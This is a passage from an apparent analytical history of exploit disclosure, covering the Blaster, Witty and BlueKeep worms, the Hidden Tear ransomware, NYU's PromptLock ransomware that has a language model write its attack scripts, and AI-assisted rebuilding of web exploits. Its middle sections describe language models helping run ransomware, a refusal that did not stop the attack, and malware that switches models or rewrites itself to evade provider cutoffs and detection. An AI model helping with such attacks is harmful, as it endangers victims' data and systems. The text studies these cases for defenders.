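Graham thought Blaster's author was "incredibly inept". The worm needed seven messages to copy itself to a new machine and never sent a lost message again, so it stopped itself from spreading on networks it clogged. Even so, it infected more than 100,000 machines in its first week, by a count of the addresses it attacked from. Graham considers such counts far too low and puts the total at well over 10 million. Microsoft later reported that its removal tool had cleaned 8 million computers.

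Blaster's author is much more likely than Slammer's to have been able to use an exploit but not build one. Last Stage of Delirium, the group that discovered the flaw, kept its exploit private, and other people supplied one. If the group had published on July 16 and the author had again needed 17 days, the worm would have arrived on August 2, so by this rough estimate withholding the exploit gained Windows users nine days. Users needed that time to install the fix. One security researcher told Lemos that banks could not test and install it in two weeks, since a network of about 65,000 addresses took several weeks to repair.

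X Focus and Moore might have given them more time by staying silent too, but other people were working on the flaw. Redmond Channel Partner's *Blaster Worm Exploits RPC DCOM Vulnerability* (2003) reported that at least three groups had published exploits for it.

### Witty

On March 8, 2004, eEye found a flaw in firewall products made by ISS, including BlackICE. ISS released a corrected version the next day, and on March 18 eEye published a general description of the flaw. The Witty worm began to spread on the evening of March 19. No exploit is known to have been public before the worm.

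*The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) estimates that the worm infected about 12,000 machines, most of them within 45 minutes. It then overwrote random parts of their hard disks until the machines crashed. The victims had all installed security software, so they had taken more care than most computer owners. The paper concludes that relying on users to install fixes had "failed spectacularly".

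It is uncertain how the worm's author worked so quickly. In *Analyzing the Attacker*, Weaver and Ellis (2004) considered that the author might have found the flaw independently, compared the new version of the product with the old one, seen eEye's description before its release, prepared most of the worm in advance, or just worked fast. They doubted that the author had compared the versions before March 18, because the notes for the corrected version did not mention a security fix and an attacker would have had no particular reason to examine a routine update. But they thought a skilled person could have written and tested the worm in under two days.

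If Witty's author worked from the public description, a skilled attacker could write the worm in a day without a published exploit. But eEye's decision about what to publish made no difference if the author had inside knowledge. Bellovin (2005), in *Analysis of the Witty worm*, reported the tentative conclusion of a study by Kumar, Paxson and Weaver that an ISS insider had probably written it. Lecture slides from the University of Texas summarize part of the study's reasoning. Some of the earliest victims were at a US military base and had addresses that the worm's random number generator could not produce, or produced too rarely, so the attacker must have had a list of them.

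Graham, the former ISS scientist, rejected this. Errata Security (2014) explains that some copies of the product monitored whole blocks of addresses, so a message to any address in a block could infect them. The US Army had many such monitors. Witty also padded its messages with leftover data from the sender's memory, and later copies carried some of that data. If the worm had started from a list of a hundred victims, that data should have contained about a hundred different patterns, but Graham found two. This is strong evidence against the list, though it doesn't show how the author learned of the flaw, and nobody has been caught.

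### BlueKeep

On May 14, 2019, Microsoft fixed BlueKeep, a flaw in the service that lets people use a Windows computer remotely. It allowed an attacker to take over Windows 7 and some older server versions without a password. Microsoft warned that someone could use the flaw to build a worm, as others had done with a different flaw two years earlier to build WannaCry, which encrypted its victims' files and demanded a ransom.

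Several researchers soon had working exploits and did not release them. Paganini's *Expert developed a MetaSploit module for the BlueKeep flaw* (2019) reported on June 5 that a researcher called zerosum0x0 had written one for Metasploit. It could take complete control of a server in 22 seconds. Anderson's *BlueKeep Exploit Developed That Allows Full Takeover of Windows 7* explains that zerosum0x0 considered it too dangerous to publish yet. Trend Micro's *Metasploit Publishes Working BlueKeep Exploit* (2019) reports that the other exploits announced over the summer were usually private too, or their authors had made them harmless.

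Until September, the researchers showed only that an attack was possible. On September 6, 115 days after the fix, the security company Rapid7, which by then owned Metasploit, released an exploit based on zerosum0x0's code. Rapid7's *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) limits the exploit to the 64-bit versions of Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2. According to Rapid7's *Initial exploit PR for BlueKeep* (2019), the team had received the code earlier in the summer, and volunteers had since tested and extended it.

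The first known attacks came eight weeks later. Tenable's *CVE-2019-0708* reports that two researchers confirmed them on November 2, and that the attackers were installing software that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Microsoft's *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks, explained* (2019) traced the attacks to the Metasploit exploit, which people were running against one network after another without using a worm. Microsoft had been able to detect that exploit since early September, so its release had helped defenders too.

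Nobody is known to have used BlueKeep in an attack before the exploit was released, which suggests that the people behind the November attacks could not build one themselves or did not think it worth the effort. Withholding the tool therefore seems to have delayed them by months. The evidence that withholding it prevented a worm is weaker, because the public exploit often crashed the target instead of taking it over. Toulas, in *BlueKeep Exploit Gets More Reliable with BSOD Problem Fix*, thought it too unreliable to spread a worm to the hundreds of thousands of machines that were still vulnerable. If a team of specialists could not make the exploit dependable over a summer, a worm's author might have failed with or without their code.

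### What attackers would have had anyway

Even if the published code saved Slammer's author weeks of work, that would hardly have mattered. Litchfield guesses, partly from tests of clients' networks, that when the worm arrived, six months after Microsoft released the fix, nine out of ten SQL servers still lacked it. His clients may not have been typical, but if he is roughly right, an author who needed a month to write the exploit without the published code would have found nearly as many victims. Publication could still have caused the worm if the code, or Litchfield's prediction of a worm, gave the author the idea. We don't know whether it did, because nobody has identified the author.

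The same guess counts against one of the main arguments for demonstrations, that they persuade people to patch their computers. Litchfield had shown the exploit at a leading conference so that people would install the fix "at all costs", but few did. He thinks only one server in ten still lacked the fix right after the worm. Graham says that only a small percentage of Windows computers had the fix when Blaster struck, but so many owners cleaned up afterwards that better-written worms using the same flaw had little effect. He calls Blaster "the best thing that could've happened to the Internet", which is true only if somebody would otherwise have released one of the better worms first.

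We can't conclude from these four cases that withholding an exploit works when everyone does it, as with BlueKeep, and fails when someone doesn't, as with Blaster, because the cases differ in too many other ways. One short message was enough to exploit the flaws behind Slammer and Witty, while the BlueKeep exploit was hard to make reliable. Windows computers were also better protected in 2019 than in 2003. Graham recalls that many people moved their machines behind firewalls in the year after Blaster, and that Sasser, a more competent worm, infected fewer computers as a result. Attackers had changed too. The people who used BlueKeep wanted to earn money from other people's computers, and a worm that disrupted the whole internet would have drawn attention to them.

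A worm also needs only one author. Thousands of people may have been able to write Slammer in the autumn of 2002, but nobody released it until a Saturday in January 2003. It was the work of one person, or perhaps two, since Litchfield noticed two programming styles in the code. If they had lost interest, full disclosure would look like a success in this case. People might now cite BlueKeep as proof that withholding exploits is useless if one capable person had chosen to release a worm in July 2019.

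These flaws are also famous because of the worms that followed or that people feared. A fair comparison would include the many flaws for which someone published an exploit and little happened, and the flaws that intruders exploited quietly while researchers kept silent. It would also count the machines that a demonstration protected. In January 2003 Litchfield asked how many owners had installed the SQL Server fix before the worm, and whether they had done so because a fix existed, because Microsoft called the flaw critical, or because of his paper. His publication helped only the last group, and he had no idea how large it was.

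## Hidden Tear and PromptLock: two ransomware demonstrations

Utku Sen, a security researcher in Turkey, tried to keep some control over the code he gave away, which Litchfield could not do once Slammer's author had copied his exploit. In August 2015 Sen published Hidden Tear, a working example of ransomware, which is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that its operator can demand payment for the key. He said it was for education only, but he also expected criminals to use it, so he built in a weakness that would let him undo the damage.

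Ten years later, a team at New York University (NYU) built ransomware that used an AI language model to write its attack code during the attack. The team said it had released no usable sample. But it had uploaded copies to a malware-scanning website without saying whose they were, and a security company announced them as the first AI-powered ransomware.

### Hidden Tear's deliberate weakness

Ransomware usually creates a secret key, encrypts files with it and sends the key to the attacker's server. If the key is truly random, victims can't guess it. Hidden Tear derived its key from the computer's clock instead. Tripwire explains that anyone with ordinary technical skill could reconstruct the key from an encrypted file's timestamp and how long the computer had been running.

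The published version also encrypted only files in a folder called "test" on the desktop, and did nothing if that folder didn't exist. This protected people who ran it by accident, but a criminal could easily change the target folder.

Sen says in SecurityWeek's *Encryption Flaw Used to Crack Cryptear Ransomware* that "all my malware codes are backdoored on purpose". He wanted to limit the harm done by script kiddies, and offered to defeat most of their versions if antivirus companies asked.

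At first, the weakness made it possible to recover victims' files. In November 2015 criminals began attacking web servers with Linux.Encoder, the first ransomware for Linux, which SecurityWeek says descended from Hidden Tear. The antivirus company Bitdefender broke the encryption of all three versions. In January 2016 Trend Micro found Cryptear.B, which demanded about $500 in Portuguese. Its maker had started from a version of Hidden Tear for offline computers, which was meant to save the key on a USB stick. Cryptear.B instead saved the key in a text file on the victim's computer, then encrypted that file too. The criminal never received the key, so victims who paid would probably have got nothing back, but Sen showed that victims could recover the key from the timestamps.

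Yonathan Klijnsma, the researcher who had sent Sen the sample, still thought that publishing the code was a mistake. He saw no educational purpose in releasing complete ransomware. He also pointed out that criminals could now fix the weakness because Sen had publicly explained it. Sen had done so on his blog in late November, in a reply to critics of the project. Cryptear.B appeared about seven weeks later with the weakness still in place, so its maker either hadn't read the explanation or couldn't act on it. A more capable criminal might have fixed the weakness and changed the code enough that nobody recognized it as Sen's.

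### EDA2 and the Magic strain

Sen's next project, EDA2, was a more complete kit. It included the ransomware, instructions for customizing it and a control panel for the attacker's server, which collected the victims' keys. According to Softpedia, Sen made the encryption secure this time and hid a backdoor in the control panel. If criminals used the kit, he could enter their server and copy the keys.

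In January 2016 someone used EDA2 to make Magic, which demanded one bitcoin from each victim. Magic's server ran on a free web hosting service. The hosting company deleted the account after someone reported it, and the database of keys was deleted too, so Sen could no longer retrieve the keys through his backdoor. He told Softpedia, "I left everything on criminal's hands", apologized, and removed EDA2 from the web.

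The person who complained to the hosting company did what people should normally do about a criminal server. Sen couldn't have warned the public to leave such servers running without revealing the backdoor to the criminals. The weakness in Hidden Tear didn't depend on a server, because every encrypted file carried the timestamp needed to recover the key. Sen realized afterwards that EDA2 should at least have copied the keys to another server.

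Softpedia reported at first that not even Magic's makers could recover the files. But the makers had apparently kept the keys and used them to blackmail Sen. SecurityWeek's *Malware Developers Blackmail Creator of Open-Source Ransomware* says they offered on a forum to give victims their keys for free if he took down all his open-source ransomware. According to Tripwire, they also wanted three bitcoins from him. Sen refused, then agreed to remove Hidden Tear within three days. The blackmailers gave victims 15 days to ask for their keys by email, and at least one victim got his files back.

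The blackmailers' motive is still unclear. They called Magic an experiment and said they were not after money, although they had demanded it from their victims. Sen suspected that they were Russians who wanted to humiliate a Turk.

### Two dozen spin-offs

Sen kept his promise, but criminals had had five months to copy the code. In his Tripwire article, David Balaban called it naive to think that none of them had copied and shared it.

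A few days after the withdrawal, Kaspersky reported that it had examined one Hidden Tear variant and then found 24 more samples of the same class. SecurityWeek's *Variants Spawn From Hidden Tear Ransomware* describes the changes. One sample encrypted files on the whole desktop instead of in the test folder. Another used stronger encryption but had no server, so victims had to email the criminal to learn what to pay. Several early samples sent the key to an address that worked only inside a private network, and others didn't store it anywhere. Tripwire mentions two that sent it to example.com, a placeholder address. Without the key, the makers of these versions could not have restored anyone's files.

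These mistakes suggest that Hidden Tear mostly attracted people who couldn't have written ransomware themselves and barely understood what they had copied. Sen meant his weakness to stop these same people, and Kaspersky found that they hadn't bothered to fix the flaws he left in the code. Where the clock-based key remained, victims could recover files that the attacker could not decrypt.

Balaban writes that Hidden Tear caused a spike in ransomware attacks, but he gives no figures. Kaspersky rarely saw these samples in the wild and thought they had few victims. Would-be extortionists could also rent ransomware from its developers for 20 to 25% of the proceeds, and virus kits had let people without programming skill make malware since the early 1990s. Using Hidden Tear saved them the developers' share, but the copies were much worse than the ransomware they could have rented.

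Hidden Tear probably caused limited harm, but it is hard to find any benefit from it. Kaspersky thought it had failed completely at its purpose, because researchers could learn how ransomware worked without it. Firesheep had at least pointed to a fix that websites could make.

### Ransomware 3.0

The NYU team had a better claim to be showing something new. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that contains very little finished attack code. It carries instructions in ordinary English and sends them one at a time to a language model. The model returns a short script, which the program runs. The model then examines the result and, if the script failed, suggests corrections for another attempt. The finished code includes a backup routine that uploads the victim's files to the attacker's server if the model's script for stealing them fails.

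The attack has four phases. The scripts first gather information about the computer and list its files. The model then picks out the files that look sensitive, chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them depending on the kind of computer, and writes a ransom note that refers to what it found. A person starts the program but makes none of these choices.

Raz and colleagues used two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. They chose open models partly because anyone can download them and partly because companies that offer models over the internet block such requests and may suspend the customer's account. They tested the program on a Windows PC, a company server running Linux, and a small Raspberry Pi computer set up as an industrial controller. For each computer, they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files, with ten sensitive files hidden in each set.

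Both models listed almost all the files. The larger model identified 83% of the sensitive files on the PC, 78% on the server and 48% on the controller. The smaller model scored 5 to 10 percentage points lower on each. On the controller, the sensitive files were often settings that keep a machine running, which are harder to recognize than tax returns or passwords. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* says the models correctly flagged 63 to 96% of sensitive files, but this range seems to mix two measures. The smaller model identified 63% of the sensitive files on average, and the larger model stole, encrypted or destroyed 96% of the files it had selected.

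The program stole files in 65% of runs, encrypted them in 85% and destroyed them in 95%. The larger model always implemented the encryption method correctly, but the smaller one did so in only one of the eight runs in which its script worked. The attacker could usually adjust the decryption program to account for the smaller model's mistakes, but in rare cases those mistakes could have made the files unrecoverable, as in the worst copies of Hidden Tear.

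The larger model often refused to write a script that would display the contents of sensitive files. This step succeeded in 10 to 40% of its runs, depending on the computer, compared with 90 to 100% for the smaller model. Refusing didn't stop the attack, because the program continued to the next step. In one run on the server, the model refused to open the files but then helped encrypt nine of them, and the only effect of the refusal was a less personal ransom note.

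Each run used about 23,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The paper estimates that a run would cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's price for GPT-5, and almost nothing with a model on the attacker's own hardware. It concludes that extortionists could profit from victims who were previously too small to be worth attacking.

This conclusion goes beyond what the experiment tested. The researchers assumed that the program was already running on the victim's computer and could reach a model over the internet. The program didn't break in, spread to other computers or try to evade security software, and nobody negotiated a payment. A criminal without technical skill would still have needed help with all of that.

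The paper also reports that the attack didn't show the usual signs of ransomware, such as long bursts of reading and writing on the disk. But that finding comes from detailed recordings of one run in which the program encrypted nine files, and any program that changes so few files would show few of those signs. The researchers suggest watching for access to sensitive files, planting decoy files and controlling which programs may contact a language model. These measures would help even if the attack proved easier to spot on a real network.

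### What NYU released

Raz and colleagues say they released no usable ransomware sample. Raz also told CyberScoop (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*) that the team had withheld many scripts, requests to the model and recordings of the program's behaviour so that attackers couldn't use them.

The paper's appendix nevertheless prints the instructions that the program gives the model. A paper about ordinary malware can explain what a program does without including its code, but in Ransomware 3.0 the English instructions replace much of that code. A reader would still have to write the surrounding program, which a competent programmer could easily do. The paper therefore discloses more of the method than its statement about samples suggests.

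The team also uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a Google-owned website that scans files with many companies' antivirus products and lets researchers search for new malware. Raz said the upload was part of final testing and that none of the major antivirus products detected the program. iTnews reported that the team had not clearly marked the program as academic work, and that the program didn't function outside the laboratory. It still contained the instructions for the model, which anyone with a copy could read.

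### How PromptLock became news

Anton Cherepanov of the Slovak antivirus company ESET found the files in late August 2025. CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks* gives the date as August 25, while Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025) reports that he found them on the morning of August 26 and that ESET announced them later that day. ESET named the program PromptLock and called it the first known AI-powered ransomware. The company knew only that someone in the United States had uploaded it.

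ESET's researchers noticed several signs that PromptLock was not a criminal's finished product. The function for destroying files seemed incomplete. The bitcoin address for payments apparently belonged to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's unknown inventor, so no ransom would have reached the attacker. ESET said it had seen no attacks and that the program was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. But in its press release, ESET (2025) also wrote of a possible turning point in how cybercriminals operate, and CyberScoop's first report described the program as ransomware "in the wild", although it had never attacked anyone.

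The NYU researchers then contacted ESET. *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, says that two days after its announcement, ESET learned where the samples came from. On September 3, about a week after the announcement, ESET (2025) added a correction to its original article but still maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

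Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck", because the mistaken idea that criminals were using the program had brought it far more attention. He also told iTnews that the alarm proved such systems were "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts". That is too generous, because ESET had correctly guessed from the start that the program was a proof of concept. ESET didn't know who had written it, but even a simple program can hide its author's identity if the file is unlabelled.

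Defenders got some use out of the episode. ESET added detection for the program and published fingerprints of seven samples so other companies could search for them. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* used the sample to explain to security teams how such a program behaves. A labelled sample could have given defenders the same information without a week in which companies thought an unknown attacker might be preparing to use the program.

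### Did anyone reuse it?

No known attacks have used NYU's program or a modified copy. Cybanetix's *PromptLock Malware Analysis Report* (2025) reported no known active attacks as of late 2025. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) classifies the program as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported any actual harm.

Other people had already written malware that calls a language model. Raz and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration, BlackMamba, which had a model write code for recording what the user types. The most important case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) is PROMPTSTEAL, which a group of Russian government hackers known as APT28 used to collect documents in Ukraine. A Chinese open model, Qwen, wrote the commands during the attack. Google identified PROMPTSTEAL in June 2025 and calls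 it the first malware it had observed querying a language model in live operations. The NYU team only began its research in late July, according to NYU's student newspaper, Washington Square News (2025).

The table lists programs that call a model while they run, with NYU's own program included for comparison. It leaves out malware that criminals wrote beforehand with an AI's help.

| Program | When | Use of the model | Connection to NYU's work |
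|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMamba | Before the NYU paper | Writes code to record typing | Earlier demonstration, cited in the paper |
| PROMPTFLUX | Early June 2025 | Rewrites the malware's own code to avoid detection | Earlier and independent |
| PROMPTSTEAL | June 2025 | Writes commands to collect documents | Earlier and independent |
| Ransomware 3.0 (PromptLock) | August 2025 | Writes scripts, chooses the attack and writes the ransom note | NYU's own program |
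| HONESTCUE | September 2025 | Writes code that downloads more malware | Later, no known link |
| PROMPTSPY | Described by Google in May 2026 | Operates the screen of an Android phone | Later, no known link |
| JadePuffer | July 2026 | Carries out a whole ransomware attack | Later, no known link |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | September 2026 | Four models help choose the next action | Later, no known link |

NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* says Google's findings confirm that attackers "are now creating similar malware". PROMPTSTEAL and PROMPTFLUX came before NYU's work, though this wording could suggest that the attackers followed NYU.

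HONESTCUE appeared only weeks after ESET's announcement, so its author could have heard about PromptLock. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) compares HONESTCUE with PROMPTFLUX, which also requests code from Google's Gemini models. Google thinks one person or a small group was still testing HONESTCUE. PROMPTSPY, which Google analysed in its May *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), has even less in common with NYU's design. It sends Gemini a description of what is on a phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap.

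JadePuffer is closest to what the NYU team had warned about. ThaiCERT's *JADEPUFFER Operation Found Using an LLM Agent to Conduct Automated Ransomware Attacks* (2026) describes it as possibly the first documented ransomware attack in which a language model handled every stage. The attack began with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and went on to steal passwords and reach other systems. Raz and colleagues had left these stages out, so their paper would have given JadePuffer's operators little help with them. Cawley's *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'* (2026) reports that the data the attack encrypted was lost. Mascellino's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (2026) reports that later in July the same operation used a new program built to destroy AI models.

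Researchers could probably tell if someone had copied NYU's program. The scripts differ in every run, but the instructions stay the same and are readable inside the program. Someone who took only the idea and wrote new instructions would leave no such evidence, so we can't rule out that PromptLock, or the publicity around it, inspired someone. But most attackers interested in AI had better examples to learn from than a university paper. Russian intelligence was already using the basic technique, and in the same month that ESET found PromptLock, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude models to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them.

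### How much of this malware reaches victims

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples connected with AI in some way. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers. Most of the others were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product as bait. Many of the demonstrations came from universities or security companies, and some included ransom demands with bitcoin addresses from which nobody could collect the money.

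Demonstrations can make a threat look more common than it is. A count of samples on VirusTotal would include NYU's seven files alongside those of criminals.

Unit 42's figures can't show whether anyone reused PromptLock, because its records from customers' computers end in June 2025, two months before NYU uploaded the program. They are also weak evidence about whether malware like NYU's is harder to detect. Unit 42 concludes that existing security products catch AI-enabled malware in the usual way. But seven of its 12 samples were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that criminals had apparently written with AI help before using it, and the rest included fake installers and a conventional data stealer. None of these tests NYU's claim about programs that get new code from a model in every attack. The company that runs Unit 42 also sells these products, so it has an interest in finding that they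 work.

Real attacks have increased since then. In November 2026, Bitdefender's *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, 2026) described a ransomware attack in which a person and an AI agent shared the work. That month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly using systems of cooperating agents.

### Safeguards, limits and labels

A safeguard inside the code can help after criminals get the code, but only if they leave the safeguard in place. Hidden Tear's weak key worked as a safeguard because few of the people who misused the code could or would repair it. The same approach would work badly for NYU's program. The researchers could have told the model to use weak encryption, but even a criminal who couldn't program could have read that instruction and deleted it.

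Malware that depends on a company's model has a different weak point, because the company can cut off access. Google disabled the accounts connected with PROMPTFLUX, but it can't do the same to a model that attackers run themselves. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google's analysts were closely watching PROMPTSTEAL's use of an open model. CLOSEDQUORUM gets around the problem by using several models. According to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), it queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini, and can keep running if it loses one of them.

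Limits on release don't depend on what criminals do with the code, but they have to cover every place where it might become available. Sen set no such limits until he withdrew his projects, which was too late. NYU withheld its scripts but published the instructions and put the program on VirusTotal. NYU may have avoided misuse of the program mainly because it was impractical and skilled attackers had their own.

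A label doesn't stop criminals from using demonstration malware. Sen clearly described Hidden Tear as educational, and criminals used it within three months. But a label can help defenders distinguish an experiment from an attack. A note inside the file wouldn't be enough, since criminals could add the same note to their own malware. NYU could have told antivirus companies about the test in advance, or published the files' fingerprints on a university web page when it uploaded them. Cherepanov could then have checked whether his samples came from the test before ESET announced anything.

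## React2Shell, wp2shell and PHP2Shell: exploits rebuilt within hours

In 2003, Robert Graham's team rebuilt the Blaster exploit from Microsoft's fix in an afternoon, but most criminals had to wait for someone to publish exploit code. AI models can now do much of this work, so keeping an exploit private may delay attackers by only a few hours.

Three critical flaws in web software, made public between December 2025 and October 2026, give some idea of how long the delay lasts and how much it helps. Researchers gave each a name ending in "2Shell". A shell is a program that runs typed commands, and each flaw let a stranger run commands on a web server without a password. In all three cases the finders at first withheld their exploits.

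### React2Shell

React is a free toolkit for building web pages. React2Shell was a flaw in React Server Components, the part that runs on the web server. The researcher Lachlan Davidson reported it on November 29, 2025, and React's developers announced it and released a fix on December 3. Amazon said hacking groups linked to the Chinese state were trying to exploit it within hours of the announcement. A working exploit became public late on December 4, a little more than a day after the fix.

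Many of the first attackers used code that had been published on GitHub as an exploit but didn't work on ordinary servers. Davidson warned that some of these programs worked only if a website's developer had deliberately given visitors access to dangerous functions. Amazon watched one attacker spend almost an hour trying different versions of the attack. Exploits that don't work waste attackers' time, but they can also lead an administrator who tests with one to think a vulnerable server is safe.

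*The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, an SC Media column by Douglas McKee of Rapid7, says attackers used a public proof of concept to target more than 50 organizations within hours. McKee describes the same organizations as both "targeted" and "breached", so the figure doesn't separate attempts from break-ins. The figure also can't show that the attackers needed published code, since attempts began before a working exploit was public. Davidson's silence gave defenders about a day at most, and only against people who couldn't build their own exploit.

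### wp2shell

In July 2026 Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, found a way to take over sites that run WordPress, the software behind about a third of the web. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that Kues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and that the search took about ten hours and $25 of computing. WordPress's core program had not had a flaw of this kind for almost a decade, and brokers who buy exploits would have paid far more than $25 for this one.

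Finding the flaw still took expertise, despite the low price. Kues chose the target, steered the model and checked its output, and he says models still handle such decisions poorly. But criminals and intelligence services also employ people who can make those decisions. A few months earlier, the same team had used AI to find several critical flaws in cPanel, a program for managing websites, and attackers turned out to have been exploiting one of them two months before.

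WordPress released a fixed version on Friday, July 17. Searchlight published a warning the same day, with temporary protections for site owners who couldn't update and a website where anyone could check whether a site was exposed. It held back Kues's account of the method to give owners the weekend to update.

Administrators had often wanted exploits so they could test their own machines. The checking tool let them do this without giving them a program for breaking into other people's. An attacker can still learn from such a tool by running it against their own server and recording what it sends. How much they learn depends on the test, and a tool that only reads a version number reveals nothing about the flaw.

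Other people published exploits within hours, after comparing the new version of WordPress with the old one. When Searchlight saw that their code reproduced Kues's method, it released his full account. By July 19, less than two days after the fix, there were reports of mass attacks. Searchlight doesn't say how many of the people who rebuilt the exploit used AI. But a model that could find the flaw in ten hours without the fix would probably have needed less time if it had the fix. In the experiment by Wijayadi and colleagues, Codex completed more exploits when it had the fixed version.

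Delaying an exploit's publication by a few hours can still protect many WordPress sites, because they install small security releases automatically unless the owner has switched this off. Suppose ten million sites will update automatically at a steady rate over the 24 hours after a fix is released. If someone publishes an exploit together with the fix, almost all of them are open to attack. If the exploit appears six hours later, 2.5 million are already safe. After the first day, withholding the exploit longer helps only the owners who update by hand.

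These numbers are invented, and the real ones are much less clear. Searchlight says that automatic updates reached a significant proportion of users when the fix came out, but that millions of sites remained vulnerable. It gives no count of the sites that updated before the first attack, or of those that attackers took over. The account also advertises Searchlight's early warnings. Paying customers got one two days before the fix, and such warnings are worth more when attacks follow fixes more quickly.

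### A private demonstration to PHP's developers

WordPress is written in PHP, a programming language that more than 70% of websites use by some estimates. In 2024 one of PHP's developers noticed the first signs of a flaw in how the language handles a request that runs out of memory. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why nobody fixed it for two years. Someone had suggested how an exploit might work, but nobody could make one work. Every proposed fix had a serious drawback, such as breaking older programs, and the security team, which made decisions by consensus, couldn't agree on one. The Foundation, which pays several of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

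The security company Calif began auditing PHP on July 30, 2026, under an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, reports that Calif asked for an urgent meeting and had a small exploit running on a test system. Seeing the exploit changed the security team's mind, and everyone agreed that the problem was real. The repair was the Foundation's top priority from August 11, when Calif reported the flaw.

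PHP's developers had treated the flaw as theoretical, which L0pht had complained was how software makers responded in the 1990s. Calif persuaded them otherwise without publishing anything. But the flaw was unlikely to stay secret for years. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying mistake on the same day as Calif, and the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it on August 24.

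The repair took ten weeks. It changed 390 files, according to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026). PHP's developers release only source code, so Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and other distributors each had to prepare a version their users could install. The team also worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare, which prepared rules to protect sites that would be slow to update. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the participants wanted to release the fix and the announcement together because AI models could produce exploits so quickly. By October, close to 100 companies and projects were working under the embargo.

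### How the embargo broke

PHP planned to release the fix on October 22, along with one for a second, related flaw. The times below come from the Foundation, *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) and *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers begin to circulate online |
| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
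| October 21, 07:41 | The software distributor Chainguard publishes fixed versions |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix, a day early |

The news first leaked in an anonymous post on the forum Hacker News. The post came down, but screenshots had already reached X and Mastodon. A forum user who accidentally broke the embargo later said they hadn't known about it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. A screenshot of Calif's exploit tool also leaked. Then the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed the flaws and posted their catalogue numbers.

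These leaks contained few technical details, and many of those were wrong. People gave the flaws a severity score of 10.0, when PHP's own score was 9.2. The most common advice was to switch off a feature that tracks file uploads, but Daubois explains that this blocked only one way of exploiting one of the two flaws. None of the articles he read included the temporary protection that PHP recommended first for the other flaw. A server owner who followed the rumours could have thought their server was safe when it was still open to attack.

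The rumours did help owners who were willing to shut down their sites. Krazit reports that many did so before the fix was out. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline that Wednesday. This was expensive, but owners could protect their sites this way without knowing what the flaw was.

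The PHP team brought the release forward by one day because the vulnerability was no longer secret. It didn't release the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it, and attackers could have studied the fix before many users had an easy way to install it.

Calif's video then showed the exploit working against several targets. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread, and the Foundation says they sped up other people's work on exploits. The Foundation examined several exploits that appeared that evening and found that none worked. Volker Dusch, who works on security for the Foundation, told Barnes that several he checked worked only on a specially modified test system.

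Chainguard had received the fix in advance so that it could prepare its own packages, but it published them more than six hours early. Anyone could then compare the fixed program with the old one while users of other distributors were still waiting for the fix. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision, citing how easily the flaw could be found, how much was already public, and reports of attacks.

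Lorenc's first reason is the strongest. On October 16 one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the flaw using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt. Madhavapeddy had warned two months earlier that a rumour might be enough to find a flaw, and by October 20 everyone who followed security news had heard the rumour about PHP.

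The reports of attacks are less convincing. Lorenc said that other security companies had confirmed exploits in the wild by Tuesday night, October 20. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that they had seen only people "probing, trying to exploit". CERT/CC advises ending an embargo when attacks begin, but people can disagree about whether failed attempts count. Barnes thinks they can't count, because someone is always probing and no embargo would last. That is true of routine scanning, but requests designed for an unpublished flaw are a more serious warning, since they suggest that outsiders know about it. Even so, if the evidence justified an earlier release, most PHP users needed one too, because they get the language from other distributors and couldn't have switched to Chainguard's packages in six hours.

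### Attempts, decoys and real victims

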